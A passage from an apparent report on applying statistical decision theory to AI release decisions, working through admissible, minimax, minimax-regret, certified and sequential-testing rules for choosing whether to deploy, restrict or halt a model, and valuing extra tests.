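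Wang and Owen conclude that the criterion is wrong in such cases and keep the monotone tests. The problem arises because the criterion treats all false alarm rates up to the 5% limit as equally good. The larger rule halts 0.5% of the models that have neither ability, compared with 0.25% for the natural rule. A regulator that compared expected losses in every state would count those extra false alarms and would not conclude that the larger rule dominates.

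Different parts of a system may meet different standards. Polson and Zantedeschi compare four, including dominance and a guarantee that a monitor's false-alarm rate stays low however long it runs. They prove that none of the four implies any of the others. A developer could therefore have a monitor that is admissible by the standard for monitors and still use a dominated rule to decide how to respond to its warnings.

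### Another meaning of "admissible"

Some recent work on AI uses "admissible" to mean "permitted". *Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes simulating the outcomes of an AI system's possible policies. A policy is admissible in this sense if its probability of breaking a constraint and its average loss in the worst cases are both below limits an institution has set. Duffey then compares the expected benefits of the policies that pass.

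A rule can be admissible in the sense that a regulator permits it or in the sense that no other rule dominates it, and it can meet either condition without meeting the other. Suppose a regulator permits any rule that releases at most 10% of dangerous models without restrictions. It would permit a rule that deploys after a clean result, halts after a mixed result and restricts after an alarm, even though the three-tier rule dominates that rule. It would forbid always deploying, although no rule dominates it.

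## Choosing a rule when the prior risk is unknown

Each of the seven admissible rules in the running example is best over some range of prior risk, which can be calculated in the same way as the three-tier rule's range of 4.3% to 11.8%. Suppose a developer halts after a mixed result or an alarm and deploys after a clean result. Switching to restricting after a clean result would raise its expected loss by 1.6 for an acceptable model and lower it by 8 for a dangerous one. The two rules therefore have equal expected loss when the prior odds that the model is dangerous are 1.6/8, or 0.2, which is a prior risk of 16.7%.

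The table gives the range for every rule. In the last column, the losses from deploying and restricting a dangerous model are ten times as high, at 1,000 and 200.

| Clean | Mixed | Alarm | Best if the prior risk is | Best if those losses are ten times as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | Deploy | Deploy | below 0.28% | below 0.028% |
| Deploy | Deploy | Restrict | 0.28% to 0.83% | 0.028% to 0.083% |
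| Deploy | Restrict | Restrict | 0.83% to 4.3% | 0.083% to 0.44% |
| Deploy | Restrict | Halt | 4.3% to 11.8% | 0.44% to 1.3% |
| Deploy | Halt | Halt | 11.8% to 16.7% | 1.3% to 2.0% |
| Restrict | Halt | Halt | 16.7% to 76.2% | 2.0% to 24.2% |
| Halt | Halt | Halt | above 76.2% | above 24.2% |

People who disagree about the prior risk need to resolve their disagreement only if their estimates fall in different rows. If one member of a release committee believes the risk is 5% and another believes it is 11%, both should support the three-tier rule. Members who believe it is 11% and 13% disagree about what to do after a mixed result, but their preferred rules have similar average losses. At 13%, the average loss is 3.17 under the three-tier rule and 3.04 under the rule that halts after a mixed result.

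If every loss in the dangerous state is ten times as high, the same seven rules remain undominated, because multiplying those losses by the same number doesn't change which rules dominate others. But the odds at each boundary fall to a tenth of their previous value, so deploying after a clean result stops being optimal at a prior risk of 2.0% instead of 16.7%. The members who put the prior risk at 5% and 11% would still agree, but they should now restrict after a clean result and halt after anything else.

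### Where a prior risk could come from

A developer could estimate the prior risk from its earlier models. If it has released 20 and all were harmless, the 95% upper limit on the proportion of dangerous models is 13.9%, which leaves five of the seven rules possible. Two standard ways of getting a single figure lead to different rules. Adding one dangerous and one harmless model to the record gives 1/22, or 4.5%, which favours the three-tier rule. Adding half of each gives 0.5/21, or 2.4%, which favours restricting after an alarm. The developer would need a record of 69 harmless models to bring the upper limit below 4.3%. Even then, the record may not apply to a model that can do things none of its predecessors could.

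Incident records cover only released models, which have usually been tested. Suppose a developer releases models only after a clean result, and 2% of the released models later prove dangerous. That 2% is a posterior risk, since it already reflects the clean results. Dividing its odds by the likelihood ratio of 0.125 gives a prior risk of 14%. A developer that used 2% as its prior would count the clean result twice and choose a rule two rows too lenient. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, describes a similar problem for regulators. Once an approval process exists, nobody observes the proposals it discourages, so it is hard to know how many would have been bad.

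A developer can ask experts to forecast the risk from a new kind of model, but it then has to combine their forecasts. If three experts say 1%, 3% and 30%, the median is 3% and the mean is 11.3%. Using the median favours restricting the model after an alarm, while using the mean favours halting. The mean is the right choice for someone who trusts the three experts equally, because a rule's average loss is linear in the prior risk, but it depends heavily on the most worried expert's forecast. The developer should also ask for forecasts before the experts learn the test results, or it will again count the results twice.

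*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) criticises precise priors that lack a credible basis. Its example is survey data with missing answers, where a Bayesian has to assign probabilities to assumptions about the people who did not reply. Dominitz and Manski write that there is commonly little credible basis for these probabilities, and that a larger survey with the same response rate does not help. A prior for a new kind of AI model has a similar weakness, since more records of older models do not show how different the new one is.

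### The minimax rule

The *minimax rule* is the rule with the smallest worst expected loss across the states. A developer can find it without knowing the prior risk. Among the seven rules, restricting after a clean result and halting after any other has expected losses of 3.6 and 2 in the two states, so its worst is 3.6. Every other rule without randomisation has a worst expected loss of at least 10.

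Randomising helps slightly. Suppose the developer halts after a mixed result or an alarm, and after a clean result restricts with probability *q* and otherwise deploys. Its expected losses are:

- if the model is acceptable: 2 + 1.6*q*
- if the model is dangerous: 10 − 8*q*

As *q* rises, one loss increases and the other decreases, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. They are equal at *q* = 8/9.6 = 5/6, where both are 3.33.

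This rule guarantees an average loss of 3.33 whatever the prior risk, which is a poor result when danger is rare. At a prior risk of 1%, the best rule for that risk has an average loss of 0.68, about a fifth as much.

Like every admissible rule, the minimax rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior risk. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, describe a common method for finding minimax rules, which treats the problem as a game against an opponent who chooses the prior. The opponent's best choice is called the *least favourable prior*, and the minimax rule is Bayes-optimal for it. In the running example, this prior is 16.7%, where the best rule has an average loss of 3.33. At any other prior risk, the best rule has a lower average loss.

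The usual complaint against minimax is that it is too pessimistic. According to Dominitz and Manski, the statistician Leonard Savage made this complaint in a 1951 review of Wald's book. Tetenov notes that a regulator using the minimax criterion would never approve an innovation. The running example seems to avoid this problem only because it sets the loss of the correct action to zero in each state. Suppose the developer instead measures every outcome against not releasing the model. Halting then has a loss of 0 in both states. For an acceptable model, the loss is −10 for deploying and −8 for restricting. For a dangerous model, the losses are still 100 for deploying, 20 for restricting and 0 for halting. Always halting now has a worst expected loss of 0. Every other rule sometimes releases a dangerous model, so its worst expected loss is positive, and the minimax rule is to halt every model.

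The developer has subtracted 10 from every loss in the acceptable state without changing the models or the tests. If it knew the prior risk, the subtraction would cancel out when it compared the rules' expected losses, but it does change the minimax rule.

### When a rival releases a similar model anyway

Harm that the developer cannot prevent has the same effect. Suppose a rival is about to release a similar model. If this kind of model is dangerous, the rival's release will do harm of 30 whatever the developer does, so every loss in the dangerous state rises by 30.

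| Rule | Expected loss if acceptable | Expected loss if dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Three-tier | 0.8 | 49 |
| Restrict after clean, halt otherwise | 3.6 | 32 |
| Always halt | 10 | 30 |

The minimax rule is to always halt, whatever the test results, because always halting gives a loss of 30 for a dangerous model and every other rule gives a higher one. The minimax rule would be the same for any unavoidable harm of 10 or more, even if the model were very unlikely to be dangerous. At a prior risk of 5%, always halting has an average loss of 11, compared with 3.21 for the three-tier rule.

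Halting does not reduce the rival's 30, and the rival's release does not by itself justify a more lenient rule. This matters for company policies with clauses about competitors. A developer would have reason to change its rule only if the rival's release changed the difference between the developer's own options, for example because criminals who could use the rival's model would gain little from a second one.

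*Minimax regret* avoids the problem. The regret of an action is its loss minus the loss of the best action in the same state, and the minimax-regret rule has the smallest worst-case expected regret. If the model is dangerous, the best action is halting, which now has a loss of 30. Subtracting 30 from every loss in that state restores the original table, so the minimax-regret rule is the same with or without the rival. It halts after a mixed result or an alarm and restricts five sixths of the models with a clean result, and its worst-case expected regret is 3.33. In the original example, the best action in each state has no loss, so regret equals loss and this is also the minimax rule.

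### The case for minimax regret

Manski has argued for minimax regret since 2004. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, give two reasons for using it. A rule with a small maximum regret is close to the best possible in every state, so its user doesn't need to know which state is true. And when there are only two actions, expected regret is easy to interpret, because it is the probability of choosing the wrong action multiplied by the loss from that mistake.

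For a release decision, the probability of a miss is therefore weighted by the resulting harm, and the probability of a false alarm by the benefit lost. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions (2026)* contrasts this with hypothesis testing, which treats the two error probabilities differently and ignores the size of the loss from each error. In their paper on superintelligence, Dominitz and Manski describe Bayesian, minimax and minimax-regret choices as reasonable. They say that decision theory does not rank these choices, and they do not claim that it proves their own criterion right.

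One objection to minimising the worst regret is that adding an option nobody would use can change the choice. Suppose the developer could also publish the model's weights, with a loss of −20 if the model is acceptable, because many more people would benefit, and 10,000 if it is dangerous. Publishing is now the best action for an acceptable model, so the regret of every other action in that state rises by 20. The three-tier rule has an expected regret of 20.8 if the model is acceptable and 19 if it is dangerous. Restricting after a clean result and halting otherwise has expected regrets of 23.6 and 2. Among rules that don't randomise, the three-tier rule now has the smallest worst regret, whereas the other rule had it before publishing was an option.

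The developer would not publish the weights under either rule, yet having the option to publish has made it more lenient. Someone who wants to stay close to the best achievable outcome may accept this, because publishing raises the best outcome for an acceptable model. But a release committee would find it awkward to justify deploying more models on the grounds that it had rejected an even riskier plan. In this example, the option to publish does not change the minimax rule, and it changes the Bayes-optimal rule for a given prior only if the prior risk is low enough to make publishing worthwhile.

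A minimax-regret rule can also ignore the data. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) describes a result by the economist Jörg Stoye about choosing each patient's treatment by a characteristic that varies continuously, such as exact blood pressure, so that no two patients have exactly the same value. If the researcher doesn't know how well either treatment works and assumes nothing about whether patients with similar values respond similarly, the minimax-regret rule is to toss a coin for everyone, whatever the trial found. Stoye later showed that limiting how much the characteristic can matter can make it optimal to combine data from different patients. An AI developer that assumed nothing about how test prompts relate to real ones would have the same problem. It has to assume some limit on the difference between them before the tests can inform its rule.

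### Using a range of priors

A developer may have no single figure for the prior risk but still reject 0.01% and 90% as absurd. If it can defend a range, it can compare the rules' average losses over that range. Suppose the range is 1% to 20%. The next table gives each rule's average loss at the two ends and how much that exceeds the average loss of the Bayes-optimal rule for the same prior risk.

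| Rule (clean, mixed, alarm) | Loss at 1% | Loss at 20% | Excess at 1% | Excess at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy, restrict, restrict | 0.68 | 5.92 | 0 | 2.64 |
| Deploy, restrict, halt | 0.98 | 4.44 | 0.31 | 1.16 |
| Deploy, halt, halt | 2.08 | 3.60 | 1.40 | 0.32 |
| Restrict, halt, halt | 3.58 | 3.28 | 2.91 | 0 |

To find a rule's highest average loss over a range of prior risks, or its largest gap from the lowest achievable loss, it is enough to check the two ends of the range. Each rule's average loss is a straight line in the prior risk, so it is highest at one end. The lowest achievable loss at each prior risk is the lowest of these lines, which together form a curve that bends downwards. The gap between any one line and this curve is therefore also largest at an end.

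Without randomisation, restricting after a clean result and halting otherwise has the smallest worst-case loss, 3.58. The three-tier rule has the smallest worst-case excess over the best rule for the same prior risk, 1.16. The two criteria favour different rules because worst-case loss includes losses that no rule could avoid, while the excess leaves them out. At a prior risk of 20%, the three-tier rule has an average loss of 4.44, all of which counts towards its worst-case loss, although even the best rule has an average loss of 3.28. At 1%, the stricter rule has an average loss of 3.58, of which a better choice would avoid 2.91.

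The excess is a better guide for a developer that can justify its range, for the same reason that regret is a better guide than loss when a rival releases a similar model. The excess in the table is measured from the Bayes-optimal rule, whereas regret as defined earlier, and as Lim and Park use it, is measured from the action that someone who knew the true state would take. That action has no loss in the running example, so using regret over the same range would favour the stricter rule. The comparison with the Bayes-optimal rule is fairer because nobody making the decision knows the true state.

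The upper end of the range strongly affects which rule is best. If the developer can lower it from 20% to 10%, the three-tier rule is best on both criteria, with a worst-case loss of 2.62 and a worst-case excess of 0.31. Debating whether the prior risk could be as high as 20% is therefore more useful than debating whether it is 2% or 3%.

Halting 44% of the models with mixed results at random and restricting the rest would reduce the worst-case excess for the original range from 1.16 to 0.79. That reduction is probably too small to justify a randomised rule.

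### Changing the decision after seeing the result

A developer that chose its rule to protect against the worst case may not want to follow it after seeing the test result. Suppose it adopted the minimax rule but thinks the prior risk is 5%. After a clean result, its posterior risk is 0.65%, and it would rather deploy. But the minimax rule requires it to restrict in five cases out of six, which makes sense only for someone whose prior risk was 16.7%. Lim and Park call this dynamic inconsistency. They suggest checking a minimax or minimax-regret rule by finding its least favourable priors, updating them with the data, and asking whether anyone could hold the resulting beliefs.

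One of their examples, taken from Stoye, is a trial with 1,100 patients in which the old treatment succeeded in 550 of 1,000 cases and the new one in 99 of 100. The minimax-regret rule chooses the old treatment because its successes exceed its failures by 100, compared with 98 for the new one. Under every least favourable prior, the true success rates differ by about 2.3 percentage points, but the observed difference was 44 points, with a standard error of about 2.

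The example is extreme, because the rule is designed for trials that assign each patient by a fair coin toss, which would almost never split 1,100 patients so unevenly. However, in Lim and Park's simulated trials with 1,000 observations, the rule also sometimes kept the old treatment when an ordinary 5% test favoured the new one, mostly when success rates were close to 0 or 1. Harm rates in AI safety tests are often close to zero, so a developer comparing two models with this rule should check for the same problem.

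The minimax-regret rule can also ignore strong evidence that is only partly relevant. In one example, two studies estimate a policy's effect in other places, each with a standard error of 1. The true effect in the target area could differ by up to 2 from the effect in the first study's area, and by up to 1 from the effect in the second's. The first study finds an effect of 5, and the second finds −0.05. The rule uses only the second study, which is more relevant, and rejects the policy. Yet the first study still suggests a benefit of at least 1.04 after subtracting 1.96 for sampling error and 2 for the difference between places. A developer with one small but very realistic test and one large but artificial test could discard strong evidence in the same way.

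Lim and Park propose choosing in advance a set of beliefs, such as a confidence region, for each possible test result. The developer then takes the action with the smallest worst-case loss or regret over the set for the result it observes. It has no reason to change its mind after seeing the result, because the rule already specifies the action it would choose at that point.

This can create a different problem. Suppose the prior risk is between 1% and 19%, and the developer updates both ends of the range. The table gives the posterior risks and each action's worst average loss.

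| Result | Posterior risk | Deploy | Restrict | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.13% to 2.8% | 2.8 | 2.5 | 10.0 |
| Mixed | 2.9% to 41.3% | 41.3 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| Alarm | 8.3% to 67.9% | 67.9 | 14.2 | 9.2 |

Taking the smallest figure in each row gives a rule that restricts after a clean or mixed result and halts after an alarm. Its expected losses are 2.4 for an acceptable model and 11 for a dangerous one. Deploying after a clean result and halting otherwise has losses of 2 and 10, which are lower in both cases, so it dominates the first rule. The developer mistakenly assumed different priors in different parts of the calculation. Restricting makes sense after a clean result only if the prior risk is at least 16.7%, and after a mixed result only if it is at most 11.8%.

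A developer that compared worst-case losses in advance would have chosen the dominating rule, but would want to abandon it after a clean or mixed result. In this example, it can avoid both a dominated rule and one it would want to abandon by using the excess over the Bayes-optimal loss, which leads to the three-tier rule whether it decides in advance or after each result. That agreement may not hold for other numbers, so a developer should check whether the action it would take after each result matches its rule, and whether the resulting rule is dominated.

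### Setting a maximum miss rate

A developer can also avoid using a prior by setting a maximum miss rate and choosing the rule that meets it with the fewest false alarms. This is Neyman and Pearson's approach, with "dangerous" as the null hypothesis. If the only actions are deploying and halting, the developer in the running example can deploy after every clean result under a maximum of 10%, and halts 20% of acceptable models. Under a maximum of 5%, it would also have to halt half of the models with clean results, chosen at random, which would raise the false-alarm rate to 60%.

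The 5% limit implies a prior risk of 44%, the level at which a developer with losses of 100 and 10 should be indifferent between deploying and halting after a clean result. A developer who accepts this limit but believes the prior risk is 5% gives up far more benefit than their own losses justify.

A limit on misses also does not settle whether to restrict or halt a model. Three of the seven rules release 10% of dangerous models without restrictions and differ only in what they do after a mixed result or an alarm. A limit on the expected loss for a dangerous model would help choose between them. If that limit were 20, the three-tier rule would have the smallest loss for acceptable models among the rules without randomisation that met it.

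A regulator may prefer an error limit to a prior because the limit is easier to explain and audit. But the limit should depend on the losses, so the same one will not suit every release.

### What conventional thresholds imply

Medical trials usually allow up to a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a new treatment differs from the old one, and a 10% to 20% chance of missing a real difference. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) argues that the theory of hypothesis testing gives a doctor no reason to accept a so much higher chance of the second error than the first.

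*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) gives an example in which the convention protects against the wrong error. Wrongly adopting a new treatment would shorten patients' lives by two thirds of a year on average, and wrongly rejecting it would cost them four years. With error rates of 5% and 20%, the expected regrets are:

- if the old treatment is better: 0.05 × 2/3 = 1/30 of a year
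- if the new treatment is better: 0.20 × 4 = 4/5 of a year

Swapping the two error rates changes the regrets to 2/15 and 1/5 of a year, so the maximum falls from 4/5 to 1/5.

AI developers could make the same mistake through their choice of hypothesis. If they test the hypothesis that a model is acceptable, using a 5% significance level, they limit false alarms to 5%. A developer using the tests in the running example could then halt only after an alarm, and would deploy 55% of dangerous models. Testing the hypothesis that the model is dangerous would instead limit misses to 5%.

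Tetenov worked out in 2012 how much more someone must care about one error than the other to justify a conventional level. He considered an innovation with an uncertain effect and an estimate that follows a normal distribution. The regulator adopts the innovation if the estimate exceeds a threshold. It multiplies the regret from wrong adoptions by a weight *K*, and then chooses the threshold that makes the larger of the two worst-case regrets as small as possible. As Opocher explains, this threshold makes the two worst-case regrets equal after weighting:

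*K* × worst regret from wrong adoption = worst regret from wrong rejection

For a 5% test, the threshold is 1.645 standard errors above zero. The worst regret from a wrong adoption is then about 0.0082 standard errors, because the regulator rarely adopts an innovation that does much harm. The worst regret from a wrong rejection is about 0.84, because the regulator often rejects innovations with a moderate benefit. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a weight *K* of about 102. A 1% test corresponds to a weight of about 970, and a weight of 10 corresponds to a test at about the 20% level. If *K* is 1, the threshold is zero, so the regulator adopts any innovation with a positive estimate, which is a 50% test.

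A regulator that releases a model only when a 5% test rejects the hypothesis that releasing it does more harm than good is therefore acting as if each unit of harm mattered 102 times as much as a unit of lost benefit. This weight is in addition to any difference in the size of the losses, which the regret already includes.

The weight depends on how the regulator measures mistakes. Tetenov also gives the textbook calculation, in which every wrong adoption counts as a loss of *K* and every wrong rejection as a loss of 1, however large the effect. A 5% test can then miss a tiny benefit almost 95% of the time, and since 0.05 × 19 = 0.95, the weight is 19. For a 1% test it is 99. The same 5% threshold can therefore stand for a weight of 19 or 102, so calling it "conservative" doesn't show that it suits a particular release. Tetenov himself prefers to explain low levels as a way to discourage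 people from submitting bad proposals.

### A guarantee without a prior

Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, offer a limit on the expected loss that holds whatever the prior risk. An analyst recommends an action and reports a *certificate*, an upper bound on the action's loss that is correct with probability at least 1 − *α*. The decision-maker also has a safe option with a known loss of *C*. If losses are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the decision-maker accepts the recommendation only when the certificate is at most *C*, its expected loss is at most:

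*C* + *α*(1 − *C*)

If the certificate is correct, an accepted recommendation has a loss of at most *C*. The certificate is wrong with probability at most *α*, and the loss can then rise from *C* to as much as 1.

In the running example, suppose that halting has a loss of 10 whether or not the model is dangerous, and that deploying is the only alternative. Because a dangerous model gets a clean result 10% of the time, an analyst who treats every model with a clean result as acceptable has an *α* of 10%. The certificate for deploying is 0 after a clean result and 100 after any other, so the developer deploys only after a clean result. On the original scale, the developer's expected loss is at most 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 19. A dangerous model gives exactly that expected loss, since the loss is 100 in the 10% of cases where it gets a clean result and is deployed, and 10 in the rest. If the developer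 wanted an *α* of 5%, a clean result would not be strong enough evidence to rule out danger, and the developer would always halt.

Certificates also work when danger is a matter of degree. After 520 independent prompts with no harmful answers, the 95% upper limit on a model's harm rate is 0.57%. If each 0.1 percentage points of harm adds 1 to the loss from deployment, up to a maximum of 100, the certificate is 5.7. Since this is below the loss of 10 from halting, the developer can deploy. This procedure's expected loss is at most 14.5, whatever the true harm rate.

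Andrews and Chen prove that, for anyone who prefers lower certificates, no method does better than deriving them from confidence sets. The analyst chooses the action with the lowest worst-case loss across the states that the data have not ruled out. Certificates are therefore fairly easy to produce from results that developers already report, provided the tests resemble real use.

The limit is always higher than *C*, so someone who cares only about the worst case should ignore the recommendation and take the safe option. Andrews and Chen therefore consider a decision-maker who gives some weight to the worst case and some to an optimistic prior. The best policy for this decision-maker is either never to accept the recommendation, or to accept it whenever the certificate is at most *C* and sometimes when it is slightly higher. The more weight the worst case gets, the less often they should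 accept the recommendation when the certificate is above *C*.

For catastrophic harms, the guarantee requires very reliable tests. If the maximum loss is 1,000 instead of 100, an *α* of 10% allows the expected loss to exceed the loss from halting by up to 99. To keep the excess at 9, as in the original calculation, the developer would need an *α* of about 0.9%, so fewer than one in a hundred dangerous models could get a clean result.

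## Deciding whether to gather more evidence first

A developer with some test results can collect more evidence before choosing whether to deploy, restrict or halt. It can run more tests, or release the model to a few users and see what happens.

A limited release to gather evidence looks like a restriction but needs a different justification. In the running example, restricting is the best final action at any posterior risk between 2.4% and 28.6%, even if the developer learns nothing more about the model. A limited release to gather evidence is worthwhile only if the results could change the developer's next action.

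Restricting access can also give defenders time to prepare. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected technology partners. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the aim was to let defenders get ahead of attackers before other developers had similar models. That could reduce the harm from a later release even if Anthropic learned nothing about the model. Limited use can also produce new evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

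### What a test is worth

The value of a test is the amount by which it lowers the average loss:

value = lowest average loss without the test − lowest average loss with it

At a prior risk of 5%, a developer with no test results would have an average loss of 5 from deploying, 2.9 from restricting and 9.5 from halting, so it should restrict. With the test suite and the three-tier rule, its average loss is 1.71. The suite therefore reduces the average loss by 2.9 − 1.71 = 1.19. If running the suite would itself add a loss of more than 1.19, including losses from delay, the developer should restrict the model without testing it.

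A perfect test would reduce the average loss to zero, so it would be worth 2.9, the most any test can be worth. Di Francesco and colleagues use this upper limit in their study of weld inspections because it is easier to calculate than the value of a realistic test. For a project with 100 X-ray images of welds that did not penetrate fully, they find that further checks of the image classifier are worth at most £5,107.

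The value of the suite in the running example depends on the prior risk. Below 0.28% or above 76.2%, the best rule ignores the results, so the suite is worth nothing. Its value peaks where two actions are equally good without testing. It is worth about 1.4 at 2.4%, where deploying and restricting tie, and 4.0 at 28.6%, where restricting and halting tie. The developer is most unsure about the state at 50%, but the suite is worth only 2.2 there. Di Francesco and colleagues likewise recommend testing where the results would most improve decisions, which may not be where uncertainty is greatest. In their study, more checks would have no value for sound welds because the results would not change the choice of inspection method.

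### Running the tests again

If the prior risk is 5%, a mixed result raises it to 13.6%, and restricting then has an expected loss of 4.45. A clean result from a second, independent run would lower the risk to 1.9%, and the developer should then deploy. Any other result would raise it to at least 32.1%, and the developer should then halt. This plan has an expected loss of 2 if the model is acceptable and 10 if it is dangerous, which averages 0.864 × 2 + 0.136 × 10 = 3.09. The second run therefore reduces the expected loss by 4.45 − 3.09 = 1.36.

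The table gives the same calculation for each result. The last column assumes that delay is the run's only drawback, that the developer withholds the model while it waits, and that the losses in the example build up evenly over ten months.

| First result | Best action now | Average loss now | Average loss with a second run | Value of the run | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Deploy | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 4 days |
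| Mixed | Restrict | 4.45 | 3.09 | 1.36 | 75 days |
| Alarm | Halt | 6.79 | 3.09 | 3.70 | No limit within the ten months |

Waiting for more evidence causes a loss only if it forces the developer to do something other than what it would do on the current evidence. After an alarm, the developer would withhold the model anyway, so there is no limit on further testing. Similarly, a developer that restricts the model after a mixed result, instead of withholding it, can run more tests with no extra loss.

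A second test run is most useful after the first raises an alarm, but the developer has to count both results, because repeating a test until the model passes would raise the miss rate.

These values also assume that the runs are independent, which is rarely true when the same suite is run twice. Suppose that four reruns in five repeat the first result and the fifth is independent. After a mixed result, the second run is worth 0.23 instead of 1.36. Epanomeritakis and Viviano show how to correct for correlation between two normally distributed estimates by keeping only the part of the second that the first does not predict. If both are equally precise and their correlation is *ρ*, the variance of the corrected estimate is (1 + *ρ*)/(1 − *ρ*) times the original. At a correlation of 0.8, the variance is nine times as large, so the second study provides only as much information as an independent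 one with a ninth of the data. A developer that wants a useful second run should change the prompts, the testers or the method.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A tester can also check the evidence after every answer and stop as soon as it is strong enough. Wald published such a sequential test in 1947. It multiplies the likelihood ratios of the answers as they arrive and compares the product with two boundaries. The tester stops and treats the model as acceptable if the product reaches the lower boundary, or as dangerous if it reaches the upper one. Otherwise, the tester sends another prompt.

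The boundaries follow from the error rates the developer will accept. Let *m* be the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. All the sequences of answers that end at the lower boundary have a likelihood ratio of about *B*, so together they are *B* times as likely from a dangerous model as from an acceptable one. Their total probability is *m* if the model is dangerous and 1 − *f* if it is acceptable. The same reasoning applies to the upper boundary, *A*, which gives:

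*B* = *m* / (1 − *f*) and *A* = (1 − *m*) / *f*

Suppose a dangerous model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%, and the developer accepts a miss rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The test then stops when the likelihood ratio falls to the lower boundary of 0.0105 or rises to the upper boundary of 19.8. A model that gives no harmful answers reaches the lower boundary after 904 prompts. Each harmful answer doubles the ratio, and about 138 harmless answers cancel that out. Five harmful answers at the start would end the test at the upper boundary.

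On average, the test needs about 2,700 prompts for an acceptable model and 1,500 for a dangerous one. A test with a fixed number of prompts would need about 4,800 to achieve the same error rates. The formulas are approximate because the ratio usually jumps slightly past a boundary. They also assume that the prompts are independent.

With three final actions, more testing can be worthwhile in two separate regions. If each independent run of the suite in the running example costs 1.3 and the developer looks only one run ahead, it should act as follows.

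| Current risk | What to do |
|---|---|
| Below 2.3% | Deploy |
| 2.3% to 3.1% | Test again |
| 3.1% to 13% | Restrict |
| 13% to 61% | Test again |
| Above 61% | Halt |

Testing is worthwhile near the two thresholds, where the result could easily change the action. If a run costs only 1, the two testing regions merge into one, from 1.9% to 64%, and the developer should never choose to restrict while another independent run is available. An intermediate risk can therefore justify either restricting or testing again, depending on the cost of the next test.

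### The break-even cost of another study

All these values depend on a prior. Epanomeritakis and Viviano work out when another study is worthwhile without using a prior. In their set-up, a study estimates a policy's net benefit compared with doing nothing, and the estimate is normally distributed around the true benefit with a known standard error. The decision-maker can adopt the policy, reject it, or pay a fixed cost for a follow-up study before choosing between them. The follow-up corresponds to Chow's third option, declining to decide, with a cost attached. Epanomeritakis and Viviano look for the minimax-regret rule, counting the cost of any follow-up as part of the regret.

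They prove that this rule divides the estimate by its standard error and compares the ratio with a cutoff *τ*:

- adopt if the ratio is at least *τ*
- reject if it is at most −*τ*
- run the follow-up study if it is in between

After the follow-up, the decision-maker averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one, and adopts the policy if the average is positive. The cutoff falls as the follow-up becomes more expensive. The conventional cutoff of 1.96 is best if an equally precise follow-up costs 0.15% of the first study's standard error, or if a perfectly precise one costs about 7% of it.

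Epanomeritakis and Viviano also use the rule to calculate the *A-value*, the cost at which the best choice changes from running the follow-up to deciding immediately. A reader who knows what a follow-up would cost can compare it with the A-value. Suppose a developer expects 10 million users and estimates that releasing a model would bring a net benefit of $39 per user, with a standard error of $20. The ratio of the estimate to its standard error is about 1.96, so the A-value for an equally precise follow-up is 0.15% of $20, which is 3 cents per user or $300,000 in total. If the estimate and standard error were both ten times larger, the A-value would rise to $3 million, because a wrong decision could do more damage.

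Epanomeritakis and Viviano apply the method to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million roll-out of each. The median break-even cost of a follow-up is about $3,500, but the mean is $310,000 because a few programmes have large and very uncertain effects. If a follow-up cost $500,000, it would be worthwhile for only three programmes. When a budget covers only some follow-ups, they recommend funding those with the highest A-value per dollar. A regulator with too few testers for all the models it oversees could set its priorities the same way.

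The method assumes that the cost of waiting does not depend on the policy's true benefit, so it ignores the benefits lost during the delay. Epanomeritakis and Viviano consider this reasonable when the delay is short compared with the time the policy will last, as with a long-running anti-poverty programme. But an AI model may be replaced within a year. If the model in the example had a useful life of ten months and the follow-up took two, withholding it would lose a fifth of its benefit, or about $8 per user, far more than the break-even cost of 3 cents. The loss would also occur only if the model was beneficial, so a single fixed cost can't represent it. For most AI releases, a developer should treat the A-value as a limit on what the study itself may cost, and count the cost of delay separately.

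### Red, amber and green

Kaivanto asks when a regulator should act immediately despite scientific uncertainty. His answer uses signal detection theory, which chooses the cutoff on a noisy score that minimises the average loss. The regulator should intervene if the likelihood ratio is above the same threshold as Kaur's, which Kaivanto calls a ratio of expected error costs. He combines this cost ratio with a measure of how well the evidence separates the two states:

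*d*′ = (average score if dangerous − average score if acceptable) / standard deviation

If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and acceptable models score 0 on average, the best cutoff is:

*d*′/2 + ln(cost ratio)/*d*′

If the only options are to deploy or halt, the running example has a loss ratio of 10. A prior risk of 5% means odds of 1/19, so the cost ratio is 1 / (10 × 1/19) = 1.9. If *d*′ is 1, the cutoff is 1.14, which flags 13% of acceptable models and 44% of dangerous ones.

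When the cost ratio is very low, the cutoff is so low that almost any score leads to intervention, which Kaivanto calls a red light. The light is green when the ratio is so high that almost no score leads to intervention. Ratios in between are amber, which he interprets as "wait-and-monitor". In the next table, as in his illustrations, the light is red if both flag rates are within about 0.4 percentage points of 100%, and green if both are within about 0.4 points of zero.

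| Separation *d*′ | Red if the cost ratio is below | Green if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 0.043 | 23 |
| 2 | 0.00067 | 1,490 |

A ratio of 1.9 is amber in every row. If a dangerous deployment had a loss of 1,000 and the prior risk was 30%, the ratio would be 0.023, which is red in the first two rows and amber in the third. Weak evidence therefore makes both extremes more likely. Kaivanto uses this to explain polarisation. People who think the science can't distinguish dangerous innovations from safe ones are assigning it a *d*′ of zero, so they want to ban everything if their cost ratio is below 1 and allow everything if it is above 1.

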